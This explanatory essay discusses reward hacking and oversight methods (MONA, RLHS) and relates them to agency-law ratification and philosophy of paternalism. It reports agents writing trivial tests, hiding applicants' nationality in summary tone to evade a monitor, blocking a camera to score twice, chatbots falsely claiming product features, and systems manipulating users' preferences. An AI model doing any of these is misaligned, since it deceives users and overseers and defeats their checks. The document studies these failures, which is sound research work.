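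The real agents behaved much like this. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. It got a high reward but did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agent got less reward but did better on the held-back tests. Farquhar and colleagues gave both agents the same ratings and ran each method ten times, so the difference came from how far ahead each method optimized reward. To leave room for improvement, they told the model in its instructions that it was a bad programmer, which makes the setting less natural.

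Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner, a DeepMind researcher who worked on MONA, and raised a doubt about this result. If the rater checks only whether the tests are correct, easy and thorough tests should get the same rating, and MONA gives the agent no incentive to write thorough ones. Lindner agreed that the rater was probably the main reason the MONA agent wrote good tests. The team had instructed the rater to check correctness, but it seems to have somewhat favored thorough tests too. The team did not try rewarding correctness alone.

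Lindner defends this as realistic, since a person who can't fully evaluate tests would still find it strange if they were all the same. That is reasonable for test-writing, but it means MONA only removes the extra reward for the bad option. The overseer still has to like the good option at least slightly better.

In a second experiment, a language model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it. It then accepted or rejected the application based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality always did.

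The ordinary agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor almost never flagged a problem. The agent had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote that the applicant had a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an otherwise identical English applicant, it warned that these figures left very little disposable income.

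When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

The penalty does not seem to have taught the ordinary agent to hide. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still used the tone instead. They suspect it was already inclined not to mention nationality before this training began. An overseer can't assume a tidy summary is honest just because nobody gave the system a reason to conceal anything.

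### Approval based on simulated outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues then changed where the approval came from. They had a copy of the model that was no longer being trained decide the loan from each summary, and used the result as the summary's approval. The agent still learned from one step at a time, but the reward hacking returned. The agent again put nationality into the tone of the summary, and the copy responded to the tone.

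This result shows that one-step training is not enough. If the approval reflects the outcome, the agent gets credit for setting up a later success even when training covers only the current step. The paper lists six ways to form the approval, in rough order from safest to least safe.

| What the overseer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | Rejects plans they could not carry out |
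| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Still misses good actions they cannot understand |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from an exploit |
| Finishes the task in a simulator or in reality and uses the reward | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing an exploit |
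| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Rewards any exploit that the simulator reproduces |
| Lets the agent finish the task in the real environment | Amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect that the overseer should often predict how useful the action will be, as in their main experiments. They left testing the full range to others.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) makes a start with the smallest of DeepMind's environments. An agent on a grid has to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees this happen. If the agent first blocks the camera with another box, it can put two boxes in the hole and collect two rewards. In DeepMind's released results, an ordinary agent did this 91.5 per cent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. The MONA agent never did it and behaved as intended 99.9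 per cent of the time. Heath confirmed these figures from DeepMind's stored data, so they are not a fresh replication.

DeepMind's agent had an ideal overseer in this environment, whose approval came from a policy that already behaved as intended. Heath replaced it with an overseer that learned from examples. The best resulting agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to hack. The runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in DeepMind's, and most used a single random starting point.

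Heath's learned overseer estimates how likely an action is to lead to intended behaviour and how likely it is to lead to hacking, then subtracts one from the other. This requires labelled examples of the hack, whereas MONA is meant to work without the overseer having to recognise one. The experiment doesn't yet show that a practical overseer can train a useful agent this way, or cover the programming or loan tasks.

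### Why MONA would probably miss move 37

Farquhar and colleagues use move 37 to explain what their method, MONA, gives up. They think the move was very good because Go has a perfectly specified reward. When the reward may contain a mistake, a strategy that nobody understands might be a discovery or an exploit, and they doubt that people can always tell which. A human overseer could not have foreseen the value of move 37, so a MONA agent would have found the move difficult or impossible to learn.

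This is due more to the overseer's limits than to learning one step at a time. The paper proves that MONA finds the best possible strategy if approval is based on how the best possible player would continue. If approval instead correctly reflects how well an expert would do from each position, the agent is proven to do at least as well as that expert. A Go professional who has trained with modern programs and finds move 37 natural might now approve of it in advance, so the same training method could learn the move in 2026 even though it would have missed it in 2016.

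Missing move 37 itself would have mattered little. The greater loss would have been the less famous moves that went on to change how people play, and in Go there is no good reason to accept that loss. But someone who wants a working sorting routine and has only a few tests might gladly give up some brilliant programs to avoid one like GenProg's, which returns an empty list.

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought people could still monitor and correct. They expected it to become useful for systems whose mistakes overseers can't detect. They compared training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, because the misbehaviour that survives is the kind the monitor misses.

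### What RLHS shows people before they rate

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues at Princeton, 2025) starts from a different failure. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and a shopping chatbot has a list of the features of three televisions. None of them has 8K, but the chatbot says that two do. The customer rates the conversation highly, buys one, and later finds out that it lacks 8K. Training on the initial rating rewards the false claim.

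Liang and colleagues trace this to the person's prediction of what will follow. They define two values for the customer after the conversation:

- The foresight value is the customer's expected utility, given what the customer now believes.
- The hindsight value is the customer's expected utility, given what a separate model of the world predicts.

Suppose a suitable television at the best price is worth 1 to the customer and an unsuitable one is worth −1. A customer who is 90 per cent sure that the television has 8K resolution has a foresight value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the television lacks 8K resolution and the world model includes that fact, the hindsight value is −1. The chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing the customer's beliefs, but it can't change the television's resolution.

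In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a simulated customer talks to the chatbot and makes a choice. A language model then simulates the result, such as whether the product meets the customer's requirement, and the evaluator sees this result before rating the chatbot. The simulator has no access to the conversation, so the chatbot gains nothing by lying about the product, even if the simulator makes mistakes.

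The researchers first used language models as the customers and evaluators. They measured real benefit with a score called true utility, which is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product fails the requirement. Otherwise, it is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who pays $2,000 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,500 gets 0.75.

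One chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its true utility fell to −0.71. The same model trained on hindsight ratings got a rating of only 0.41, but its true utility was 0.18. When the small chatbot model also replaced a much larger one for the simulations, true utility was still 0.12.

### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained by the two methods, half with each. The participants had a requirement and a list of products whose features they couldn't see. They asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

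| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings (RLHF) | Trained on hindsight ratings (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The initial ratings were almost the same, so a developer could not have used them to tell which chatbot was better. Satisfaction with the first chatbot fell by 1.09 points once people knew the result, and on average they would have done better to buy nothing. Immediate satisfaction correlated significantly with true utility for the RLHS chatbot but not for the first one.

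The drop in satisfaction alone would be weaker evidence because it may partly reflect outcome bias. True utility avoids this problem because the researchers calculated it from the product and the price. But it is not a fully independent check on the hindsight-trained chatbot, because the evaluators in that chatbot's training had seen much the same information about whether the product was suitable.

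The purchases were also imaginary, and the chatbots' replies were written in advance. A buyer can quickly find out whether a television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences would need a more elaborate simulation.

### Where the two methods conflict

In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues describe RLHS as a way to reduce flattery, a single-step form of reward hacking, and cite their own loan experiment as an example of how hindsight feedback fails. They think that for future systems far more capable than people, it would be safer to use foresight approval and deal with single-step hacking by other means, such as better help for overseers.

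Each team's experiment shows the weakness of the other's method. The shoppers' immediate ratings are a form of foresight approval, because people judged one conversation before knowing its consequences. Training on similar ratings produced a chatbot that misled them. A MONA overseer is supposed to judge better than a hurried shopper and could look up the product's features, but an overseer who knows no more than the shopper would reward the same false claim.

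The loan experiment is similar to RLHS, although the tasks differ. In the loan task, a frozen model reads the agent's summary and makes a decision, and the result determines the reward. In the RLHS shop, a simulated customer listens to the chatbot and makes a choice, and the evaluator sees the result. Both agents can influence the result by influencing the decision. This is harmless in the shop, because the result measures what the customer wants, but harmful in the loan task, because the reward favours the nationality-based decisions that the designers wanted to rule out.

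Keeping the simulator separate from the advice therefore protects against lies about the result, but not against a bad choice of what to measure. If a shop simulator reported only whether a television had 8K resolution, it would not penalise a chatbot for steering customers towards one that wastes electricity.

Hindsight is also less reliable when the system can interfere with the measurement. Waiting for the test results would not have exposed the Sakana kernels that reused leftover memory. But an overseer would probably have said no if asked beforehand whether a kernel should return memory it had never written to.

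Looking further ahead doesn't solve this. Liang and colleagues calculate a limit on the error an evaluator can make in comparing two systems after seeing only the first *N* steps of the consequences. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and each step counts 90 per cent as much as the step before, the limit is 0.9ᴺ⁺¹/0.1, which is 1.09 for 20 steps and 0.05 for 50. But this limit covers only consequences that come after the evaluator stops looking, and assumes that what they see before then is accurate. In DeepMind's camera game, an agent trained to look more steps ahead was more likely to block the camera. If an AI system keeps acting while the evaluator watches, a longer wait also gives it more time to tamper with the evidence.

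Luck is another problem for ratings given in hindsight. In Christiano's example, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the better choice and 0 to the other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying off has 0.01. Arthur therefore drives across, even though a 1 per cent risk of death is far too high.

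An evaluator who rates choices only by whether they turned out best would train Arthur to take dangerous risks. Christiano instead suggests rating choices by how good they were given what Arthur could know, or giving a collapse a very bad rating and needless caution only a small penalty. With invented ratings of −100 for a collapse and 0.9 for needless caution, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 and caution has about 0.9, so Arthur stays off the bridge.

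The shop mostly avoids this problem because the chatbot can see the products' features. When a customer buys an unsuitable television, it is usually because a statement was false or missing, and the chatbot could have corrected that.

Hindsight feedback is therefore better for advice that people can't evaluate when they hear it, if reliable facts emerge later and the adviser can't alter them. Foresight approval is better for an agent that acts over many steps and could tamper with its own evaluation, if the overseer understands the task well enough to recognise useful steps. Both methods have trouble with surprising solutions. An overseer using foresight approval would probably reject move 37 along with the exploits, while one using hindsight feedback would accept it along with any exploit whose result looked good.

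Seeing the result also doesn't show whether a solution such as Claude's ticket upgrade was allowed. An overseer asked in advance could consider the airline's rule without being swayed by a satisfied customer, but would still need to know the rule's purpose.

### Explaining an action before approval

In MONA, approval doesn't depend on an action's actual consequences, but the agent's own arguments can still influence it. Farquhar and colleagues say that the agent could explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer rates it, but that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

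An explanation can help an overseer approve a good action they would otherwise have rejected. If AlphaGo could have convincingly explained the fifth-line stone to Fan Hui before playing it, he might have rated it highly, and MONA's restriction to moves people understand would have been less of a handicap. But training would then put the agent's explanations under the same pressure that made wrong answers more convincing in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

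MONA limits what an agent can gain from explaining its actions. The agent's first step earns no credit for making the overseer more trusting at the fifth, so training gives the agent no reason to build trust now and exploit it later. A misleading explanation can only increase its reward by making the current action look better than it is.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a related objection in 2020, which Filan put to Lindner. An overseer who rates an action by its likely consequences has to imagine them and can get them wrong. In Ngo's example, an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer approves it, imagining a book that will sell well and not realising that the book will be propaganda for AI. The overseer has then mistakenly rewarded a harmful long-term plan, even though the training optimised only one step at a time.

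Lindner argued earlier in the interview that a multi-step exploit would have to look at least as good to the human as an honest plan, and that the exploits a system stumbles on will usually look worse. That is plausible for an agent that simply acts, but much less reassuring for one that can describe the rest of the book to the overseer before the rating, since Filan and Lindner both accept that a very capable system might make a bad strategy look good.

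In RLHS, the evaluator sees both the chatbot's claims and what happened to the customer who believed them. This is a good way to test an explanation that makes a prediction, such as a promise that a product will meet a requirement, but a poor way to test an explanation of why a shortcut is allowed.

Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to limit each step to the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. Explanations make this advice harder to follow, because an overseer who has read a clear argument for a 500-line program may feel able to evaluate the whole program in one step when they have evaluated only the argument. Asking for several smaller pieces of code, each short enough to check without the explanation, would make it harder for the agent to gain approval by persuasion.

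## Approval after the act in law and ethics

An overseer who uses foresight approval can refuse an action before it has any consequences. Most of the designers in the earlier cases could not, because the AI system had already acted by the time they learned why its solution worked. Similarly, employers often have to decide whether to accept something an employee has already done beyond their instructions. Agency law, which deals with people who act on behalf of others, calls this acceptance ratification and attaches conditions to it.

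### An unauthorised espresso machine

In agency law, an agent is a person who acts for another, called the principal. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a text for American law students, describes an agent who goes much too far. The owner of a bicycle shop gives an assistant five dollars to fetch a coffee, and the assistant buys a $12,000 Italian espresso machine on the owner's account so that the owner will always have good coffee.

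The assistant probably had no authority to buy the machine. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), which reproduces an influential summary of American law, an agent has actual authority if they reasonably believe, when they act, that the principal wants them to act that way. The belief must fit what the principal has said or done, and someone who provides five dollars for a coffee hasn't indicated that they want a $12,000 machine.

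The owner can still accept the purchase. Section 4.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", which gives the act the same effect as if the agent had acted with actual authority. An owner who ratifies owes the seller $12,000, just as if they had ordered the machine themselves. The owner is deciding to accept a purchase made without permission, not discovering that the assistant had permission all along.

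Most of the conditions are meant to ensure that the owner's consent is genuine and that the result is fair to the seller, as DeMott argues in *Ratification*. She was the Restatement's Reporter, the scholar responsible for drafting it.

The most important condition, in section 4.06, is that the principal knows the material facts, meaning those that bear on the decision. If the assistant says the machine is on free trial, the owner doesn't commit to paying $12,000 by saying "keep it". The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification*, a model American jury instruction, requires a conscious decision made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". A Guam statute, in PolicyRisk's *18 GCA § 20211*, lets a principal cancel a ratification made with imperfect knowledge of the material facts.

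Ratification can also come too late. Under section 4.05, it has no effect once circumstances have changed so that binding the other party would be unfair. If the seller calls off the sale before the owner ratifies, the owner can't revive it under American law. Under English law, the ratification takes effect from the time of the original purchase, so it overrides the seller's withdrawal.

Without limits on timing, the owner could wait to see whether the price of espresso machines rose or fell, then accept the purchase only if it had turned out to be a bargain. The seller would have to honour the sale in one case and take the machine back in the other. DeMott compares the owner's position to holding an option. German law lets the seller demand an answer and treats two weeks of silence as a refusal, whereas Belgian law sets no time limit.

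Section 4.07 rules out partial ratification, so the owner can't keep the machine and refuse the service contract that came with it. Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, a California jury instruction, quotes a court's rule that a principal "cannot split an agency transaction". An owner who accepts the sale also takes responsibility for any false promises the assistant made to get it.

The owner must also have the legal capacity to ratify (section 4.04), and the act must be one that an agent did for them (section 4.03). A US court applied section 4.03 when it held that five companies could not have ratified an unlawful advertising text because the sender was not their agent. Under section 4.02, an owner who accepts an act only to avoid a loss can still hold the assistant liable. This would apply if the seller had already plumbed the machine in and the owner kept it only because removing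 it would cost more.

### A designer in the owner's place

A designer might have admired one of Sakana's kernels for its speed without knowing the most material fact about it, that it returned leftover memory. Under agency law, this approval would carry no weight, however sincere.

Under section 8.06 of the Restatement, an agent who wants the principal's consent to something otherwise disloyal must disclose every fact that the agent knows, or should know, would reasonably affect the principal's judgement. This standard is much stricter than telling the truth, and a true account of GenProg's sorting program that left out the missing numbers would not meet it. Section 8.06 makes an exception for principals who have indicated that they don't wish to know. A designer who approves a 500-line program without reading it has arguably made that choice and may be entitled to, but nobody else should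 treat their approval as a judgement of the program.

Designers, like the shop owner, can be tempted to wait for the results before deciding whether to approve an act, and the timing rules address this. Suppose an AI system makes ten unauthorised changes to a company's website, and sales rise after four and fall after six. If the designer calls the four creative and the six violations, the designer is only sorting the changes by whether sales rose. Late approval can also be unfair to competitors in a comparison of AI models, as it can be to the seller. If a tester sees one model's score and then decides that its shortcut was allowed, the models that avoided the shortcut are put at a disadvantage by a rule that didn't exist when they were tested.

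Under the ban on partial approval, a designer couldn't credit GenProg with closing the security hole in the web server and treat the loss of POST requests as an unrelated accident, because it closed the hole by removing them. But designers, unlike the shop owner, can usually rewrite the part they dislike. Their approval then applies to the rewritten program and is little evidence of what they think of the one the system produced.

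Continuing to use a solution is weak evidence of approval. A team that discovers a strange piece of code two years after release may keep it because other programs now depend on it. In an American case from 2008 that DeMott describes, a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client then received $25,000 from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this payment, but the court held that he had not clearly done so.

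A designer can also approve an act only on their own behalf. Anthropic, for instance, could not have ratified Claude's ticket upgrade, because the rule belonged to the fictional airline.

Ratification settles who owes what to whom, so the analogy doesn't extend to whether an AI solution works. A shop owner can validly ratify a terrible purchase, and a designer's approval could likewise meet every legal condition even if the solution didn't work. Ratification is also retroactive only in law. The owner can make the debt date from the day of the purchase but can't change what the assistant had reason to believe that day. Similarly, a designer can't change what the task allowed when the system acted.

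Ratification is reasonably safe for principals because agents have duties to them. A human agent has agreed to act for the principal, must disclose material facts when asking for consent, and may be liable for the consequences of hiding them. An AI system has none of these duties, so designers have to find the material facts themselves or train the system to disclose them.

Approval also affects future behaviour differently in training. An employer who repeatedly lets an agent's unauthorised acts pass may give the agent authority for similar acts in future, but can prevent this by accepting an act, such as the purchase of a machine, while telling the agent never to do it again. A designer who gives a shortcut a high reward during training makes similar shortcuts more likely, because the reward is only a number and doesn't include such a warning.

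### Consent to an interference

The shop owner can refuse to ratify, but a person whose friend has taken away their car keys can only approve or object afterwards. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, calls such an act paternalistic if it interferes coercively with someone mainly to protect or promote their welfare. A surprising AI solution rarely coerces anybody, but it raises the same question of whether later thanks can justify an act that nobody agreed to in advance.

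Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), thought that parents should impose only restrictions that the child will eventually welcome. In a passage that the philosopher Eric Chwang quotes, he describes parental restrictions as "a wager by the parent on the child's subsequent recognition" that they were wise. Parents have to act before they know whether the child will come to agree.

Carter developed the idea into a fuller theory, in which consent justifies paternalism whether it comes before or after the interference. It can even be enough that the person would consent if asked. According to Chwang, who defends a version of the idea, critics found many faults in her account, and philosophers no longer consider later consent a viable justification.

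One problem is that the interference can itself produce the consent. Parents who brainwashed a child into gratitude would win Dworkin's wager. If that gratitude justified the brainwashing, any manipulation that secured the person's later approval would also be justified.

Consent can count for something even when an interference helped to produce it. A child who learns to read under protest may come to love books, though she would never have missed them otherwise, and few people think her later thanks are worthless. But the parents were justified because reading is valuable, and her thanks are at most a sign of that value. Brainwashing would produce the same thanks whether or not the parents had done anything valuable, so those thanks would not be evidence of value. Similarly, a designer's approval is not evidence that a solution is good if the explanation would have won approval for a bad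 one too.

The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* goes further, arguing that later consent is not necessary when someone's ability to decide is seriously impaired. If a passer-by stops such a person from crossing an unsafe bridge and the person later condemns the interference, the passer-by was still justified if they didn't know the person would object. Interfering again would be wrong. On this view, the later verdict changes what people may do next but not whether the original act was justified.

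### Being glad afterwards

When people make a choice, they often consider whether they expect to approve of it later. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes deciding one evening whether to work on a philosophy paper or go to a film. She concluded that she should work because, if she did, she would be glad of it the next day. This reasoning seems sensible.

The same reasoning goes wrong for a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a child. If she has one now, she will love the child and be glad she had it. Harman thinks she should still wait until she is older, because her life will go much better if she does. If she waits, she will love the child she has later and be glad she waited. Her expected gladness would support either choice, so she can't use it to decide between them.

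Later approval is easier to dismiss in some cases. A drug might lead Harman to make disastrous choices and feel happy about them, or misleading evidence might convince an explorer that an expensive expedition had made an important discovery. Their later attitudes are unreasonable or rest on a mistake. The young mother makes no mistake, because it is reasonable to be glad that a child one loves exists. But she comes to love the child only after having it, and before then she has no such reason to prefer that the child exist.

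Harman concludes that expecting to be glad of an act is usually good evidence for doing it, though other facts can defeat that evidence. The reasoning works for the philosophy paper because working is the better choice, which both makes it right to work and makes her glad that she did. The reasoning fails if the gladness would be unreasonable, come from misleading evidence, or arise from attachment to someone. It also fails if people can no longer identify with who they would have been otherwise. Stronger gladness doesn't make the reasoning sound. Harman imagines a mother of four who can barely support her family and knows that she shouldn't have a fifth child. She would be mildly glad of having been prudent, but intensely glad of the child if she had one.

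Designers can become attached to solutions as well. GenProg's developers learned a good deal about writing tests from the failed sorting repair and could reasonably be glad it happened, but they would still be right to reject the program. A team that has spent two years turning a strange design into a product might find it even harder to set aside its affection for the project when judging whether the first version met the task. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, considers a related worry, that parents are unreliable advisers on having children because they are thinking of how glad they are that their own exist.

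### Approval that a nudge creates

The law professor Cass Sunstein faced a similar problem in defending nudges, which are ways of presenting choices that steer people without forbidding any option. For example, an employer can enrol new staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Sunstein and Richard Thaler had proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves", which leaves open whether people should judge before or after the nudge.

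In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) distinguishes three kinds of case. In the first, people already know what they want and a nudge helps them get it, as a clear sign helps a traveller find the right platform. In the second, people know what they want but lack the self-control to act on it. In the third, people would be content with the result of any of several nudges, or the nudge itself produces the preference by which they later judge it, so their own judgement doesn't single out one nudge as the best.

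Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* quotes Sunstein conceding that a nudge can leave people "happy and possibly grateful" even if they did not want it in advance. Such a nudge succeeds by their later judgement, but its designer can't claim to have merely carried out their earlier wishes.

A designer with a clear purpose can judge a solution by whether it serves that purpose, but one who never considered the question has no earlier preference to check it against. Cully's team, for instance, wanted varied ways of walking but had not thought about a robot walking on its elbows. In such cases, the order in which a system presents its solutions, or the reasons it gives for them, might determine what the designer wants. If the designer would have been equally happy with a different solution once it was explained, their approval gives little reason to choose this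 one.

### Whose preferences to score by

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalized the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Most training methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function, which scores what the AI system does. Carroll and colleagues instead let the function vary with the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and they write it as *R*_θ. An action can change θ as well as the outside world, and the same person may score an action very differently in different states.

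The simplest example has two cognitive states. Bob starts in a natural state, in which he doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. An AI system can either do nothing or show him some, which puts him in an influenced state where he is a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores being shown the theories at −100 in his natural state and +100 in his influenced state. Doing nothing scores 0 in both. The table adds up the scores over three steps.

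| Which Bob scores each step | Do nothing three times | Show conspiracy theories three times |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 0 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob as he is when the step begins | 0 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 0 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

A system that maximises the score at the start leaves Bob alone. A system that maximises either of the other two scores turns him into a conspiracy theorist, although it has the same options as the first system and they have the same effects on him.

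Scoring by Bob's final state gives the system what Carroll and colleagues call "carte blanche" to influence him. The system is rewarded for influencing him even if there is only one step, because the influenced Bob scores that step +100 and his original objection is ignored. If the step were scored by Bob's state when it begins, influencing him would score −100, so the system would leave him alone. Scoring by the final state resembles approval after explanation, where the person who approves has just been influenced by the system's explanation. Carroll and colleagues make a similar comparison with RLHF.

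Always scoring by the starting state isn't safe either. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and pull him back whenever he loses interest. Similarly, a designer who could never revise a first verdict would still call move 37 a mistake.

One cautious rule is to act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Natural Bob rates three rounds of conspiracy theories at −300, so this rule protects him. But it would also have blocked every good solution that looked terrible at first. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count, and find that each can reward unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be useful.

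We can't tell from the numbers alone which of Bob's judgements deserves more trust. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe an influence that seems desirable. Suppose a designer dislikes the sight of Watson and Ficici's spinning robots and scores them at −100, then learns how well they cope at high speed and scores them at +100. This designer's table would be identical to Bob's, yet most people would say the designer had learned something and Bob had been misled. The symbol θ covers both beliefs and preferences, so the model doesn't distinguish a person who has learned a fact from one who now wants something else.

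### Does knowing more make the later verdict better?

The argument for counting the later verdict has two premises and a conclusion:

1. After an explanation, the designer knows more about the solution than before.
2. A better-informed judgement has more authority than a less informed one.
3. So the later verdict should prevail.

Suppose a manager asks an AI system to reduce the average time her company takes to close a customer complaint. The system closes any complaint when the customer hasn't replied for a day. She rejects this at first because she wants the company to solve customers' problems, and silence doesn't mean a problem is solved. She approves after hearing an explanation.

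The designer might have learned from the explanation that 97 of every 100 silent customers already had what they wanted, and that the rest could reopen their complaints with one click. Or she might have learned that the company's directors look only at the average closing time, and been persuaded to care about nothing else. Her final verdict is the same in both cases, but she can tell them apart by applying her original standard to what she has just learned.

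| What she judges by | Explanation about customers | Explanation about directors |
|---|---|---|
| Old information, original standard | Reject | Reject |
| New information, original standard | Approve | Reject |
| New information, current standard | Approve | Approve |

The explanation about customers changed her verdict because it gave her information relevant to her original standard, while the explanation about directors changed it only by replacing that standard.

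The premise that she knows more is true only if the explanation is accurate. Explanations can persuade people whether or not they are true. If the figure of 97 is invented, she believes more than before but knows less about how customers are doing. An accurate explanation can still leave out a material fact, such as that the link for reopening a complaint expires after an hour. She would then know more than before, but not enough to approve.

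Whether a better-informed judgement has more authority depends on what the judgement is about. For beliefs, Harman considers the principle that people should believe now what they expect to believe later, if they will then be at least as well placed to judge. Some philosophers accept this because beliefs are meant to be true and the truth doesn't change in the meantime, so people can defer to their later selves as they would to an expert. This is a reason to trust the manager's later view of how many customers are satisfied, if she has checked the figure.

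The equivalent principle for preferences fails, as the young mother's case shows. Harman also imagines a recruit who joins the army reserves, becomes more respectful of authority, and comes to value that change. The recruit would know more about army life, but this wouldn't make the new values right for the person deciding whether to join. Similarly, the manager's knowledge of what the directors want doesn't make closing times more important than customers.

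A new standard can still be better than the old one. Go professionals who have trained with modern programs judge some positions differently from their teachers, and they have won and lost enough games to justify the change. The manager has no comparable experience to support her new standard. Even if she did, she could not assume that the system should have followed the standard before she adopted it.

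Permission is separate from both facts and values. It depends on what the manager asked for and what she meant by it when the system acted. New facts can still show her what her original purpose implied in a situation she hadn't foreseen. If she always wanted the company to close complaints once customers were satisfied, the figure of 97 shows that the rule served that purpose for most silent customers, and she may reasonably conclude that the rule was within the task. But if she has merely stopped caring about the other customers, she has changed the task.

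The conclusion that the later verdict should prevail is therefore too broad. The manager may be entitled to adopt a new standard for future complaints, as a shop owner may decide to keep an espresso machine, but that doesn't show that the system had permission when it acted.

Even when the premises hold, they favour the designer's best-informed verdict, which may not be the one she gives right after the system explains itself. If she then hears from a customer who missed the deadline for reopening a complaint, she will know more, and the same argument will support whatever she decides at that point.
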